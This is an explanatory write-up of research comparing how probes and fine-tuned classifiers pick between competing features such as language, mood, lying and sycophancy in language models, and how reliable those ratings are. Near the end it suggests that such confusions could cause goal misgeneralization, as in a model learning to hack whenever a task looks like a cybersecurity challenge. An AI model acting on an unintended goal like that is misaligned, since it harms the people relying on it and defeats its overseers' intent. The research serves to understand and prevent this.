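In another test, the author trained classifiers on three of the four kinds of passage, labelling the third kind by the weaker feature. This moved nearly every pair towards that feature, by 10 to 20 nats, and the classifier got the fourth kind right in 69% of cases. The classifier failed systematically when the ratings differed by more than about 12.7 nats, mostly for features such as lying. When the stronger feature was leetspeak, the third kind of passage had almost no effect.

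A classifier can fail here even if it uses the weaker feature. Suppose the training set contains Spanish code and English code in class X and English prose in class Y. The rule "Spanish or code" fits all three groups, but it puts Spanish prose in class X, just as a rule based on language alone would.

### Where one number is not enough

If each feature had a single fixed strength, reversing a pairing would not change which feature wins. Reversal does not change the winner for probes. After it, the probe points along u − v and the test passage lies at u + v, so the score is still ‖u‖² − ‖v‖².

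This rule sometimes failed in fine-tuning. The model learned mood when it trained on confident, happy passages against hedged, sad ones, but it learned confidence when it trained on confident, sad passages against hedged, happy ones. Reversing the pairing also changed which feature the model learned when sycophancy was paired with hedging, and when the presence of an argument was paired with an inserted string. This usually happened when the two features had similar directions in the activations, but some similar pairs showed no large difference, and the author found no conclusive explanation.

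In about 40% of fine-tuning runs with closely matched features, the model gave the same answer to almost every passage and used neither feature. Training again on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model used. So a model won't necessarily use both features a little when their ratings are close.

The contests also involve only two features at a time. With six features, the agreement between probes and fine-tuning partly broke down, in a way that depended on the layer. Real datasets usually contain many predictive features, which limits how well pairwise ratings can predict what a model learns from them.

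### Naming the intended feature

The model was then told which feature to use. For example, a prompt might tell it to classify passages by how many specific figures they contain and ignore everything else. The passages and labels stayed the same, so every feature's correlation with the label was unchanged.

With fine-tuning, naming a feature in the instruction made the classifier favour it more in a large majority of cases, including most of those where the classifier had favoured a competing feature. The classifier favoured some of the strongest features less when they were named, perhaps because it already favoured them almost as much as it could. Naming a feature barely changed the results of probes on activations averaged over the passage, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have affected those activations.

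The instruction changed the model's answer much more than its representation of the passage. A fine-tuning rating therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model and the training method.

### Lying, sycophancy and larger models

Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI had some of the lowest ratings. Lying and sycophancy may be hard to extract because the model has to compare a claim with facts it has learned, whereas it can recognise Spanish from almost any word. The post doesn't test this explanation.

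The author repeated the contests for these features with Qwen3.6-27B, which has about 16 times as many parameters, using the same passages. The fine-tuning ratings all rose, a lot for harmful advice and less for the others, but most remained low. Naming the feature also worked well for all of them, including lying. Probes improved less. Correlations in the training data can't explain the change, since the data were identical. Greater capacity might explain it, but the larger model also came from a later generation and had different pretraining.

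The post suggests that similar confusions could cause goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns an unintended goal that fits its training. For instance, if instructions to hack appear only in cybersecurity challenges, a model might learn to hack whenever a task looks like such a challenge. The main experiments test only classifiers, but in a smaller check the author trained models to behave differently on the two classes, such as cheerfully on one and gloomily on the other. When two features had clearly different ratings, the behaviour always depended on the same feature as the classifier's labels.

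### How reliable are the ratings?

The author is about 80% confident that the overall account is correct, but thinks at least one conclusion is probably wrong. Nobody reviewed the code in detail. The checks were mainly reading the AI-written reports, running an automated reviewer and confirming that the code reproduced the main figures. The author is most concerned about the generated passages, which were only spot-checked.

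The appendix is also inconsistent about which features the check of transfer between models used. It lists that check among those that used an earlier set of 21 features, then describes it as covering all 37. The choice matters because the rank correlation between probe and fine-tuning ratings was 0.87 for the earlier set and fell to 0.63 after the author added more inserted marks and safety-related features.

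No one appears to have independently replicated the ratings. Other work has found similar confusions in less artificial training data. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that language models learn to associate sentence structure with subject area, and that this association can override the meaning of a prompt. In an example from *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5 + 8 = 13 and answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The paper attributes such failures to features that happen to correlate with a behaviour in the training data. These findings make it more plausible that the problem occurs outside artificial contests, but they don't test whether one rating per feature can predict what a model learns.
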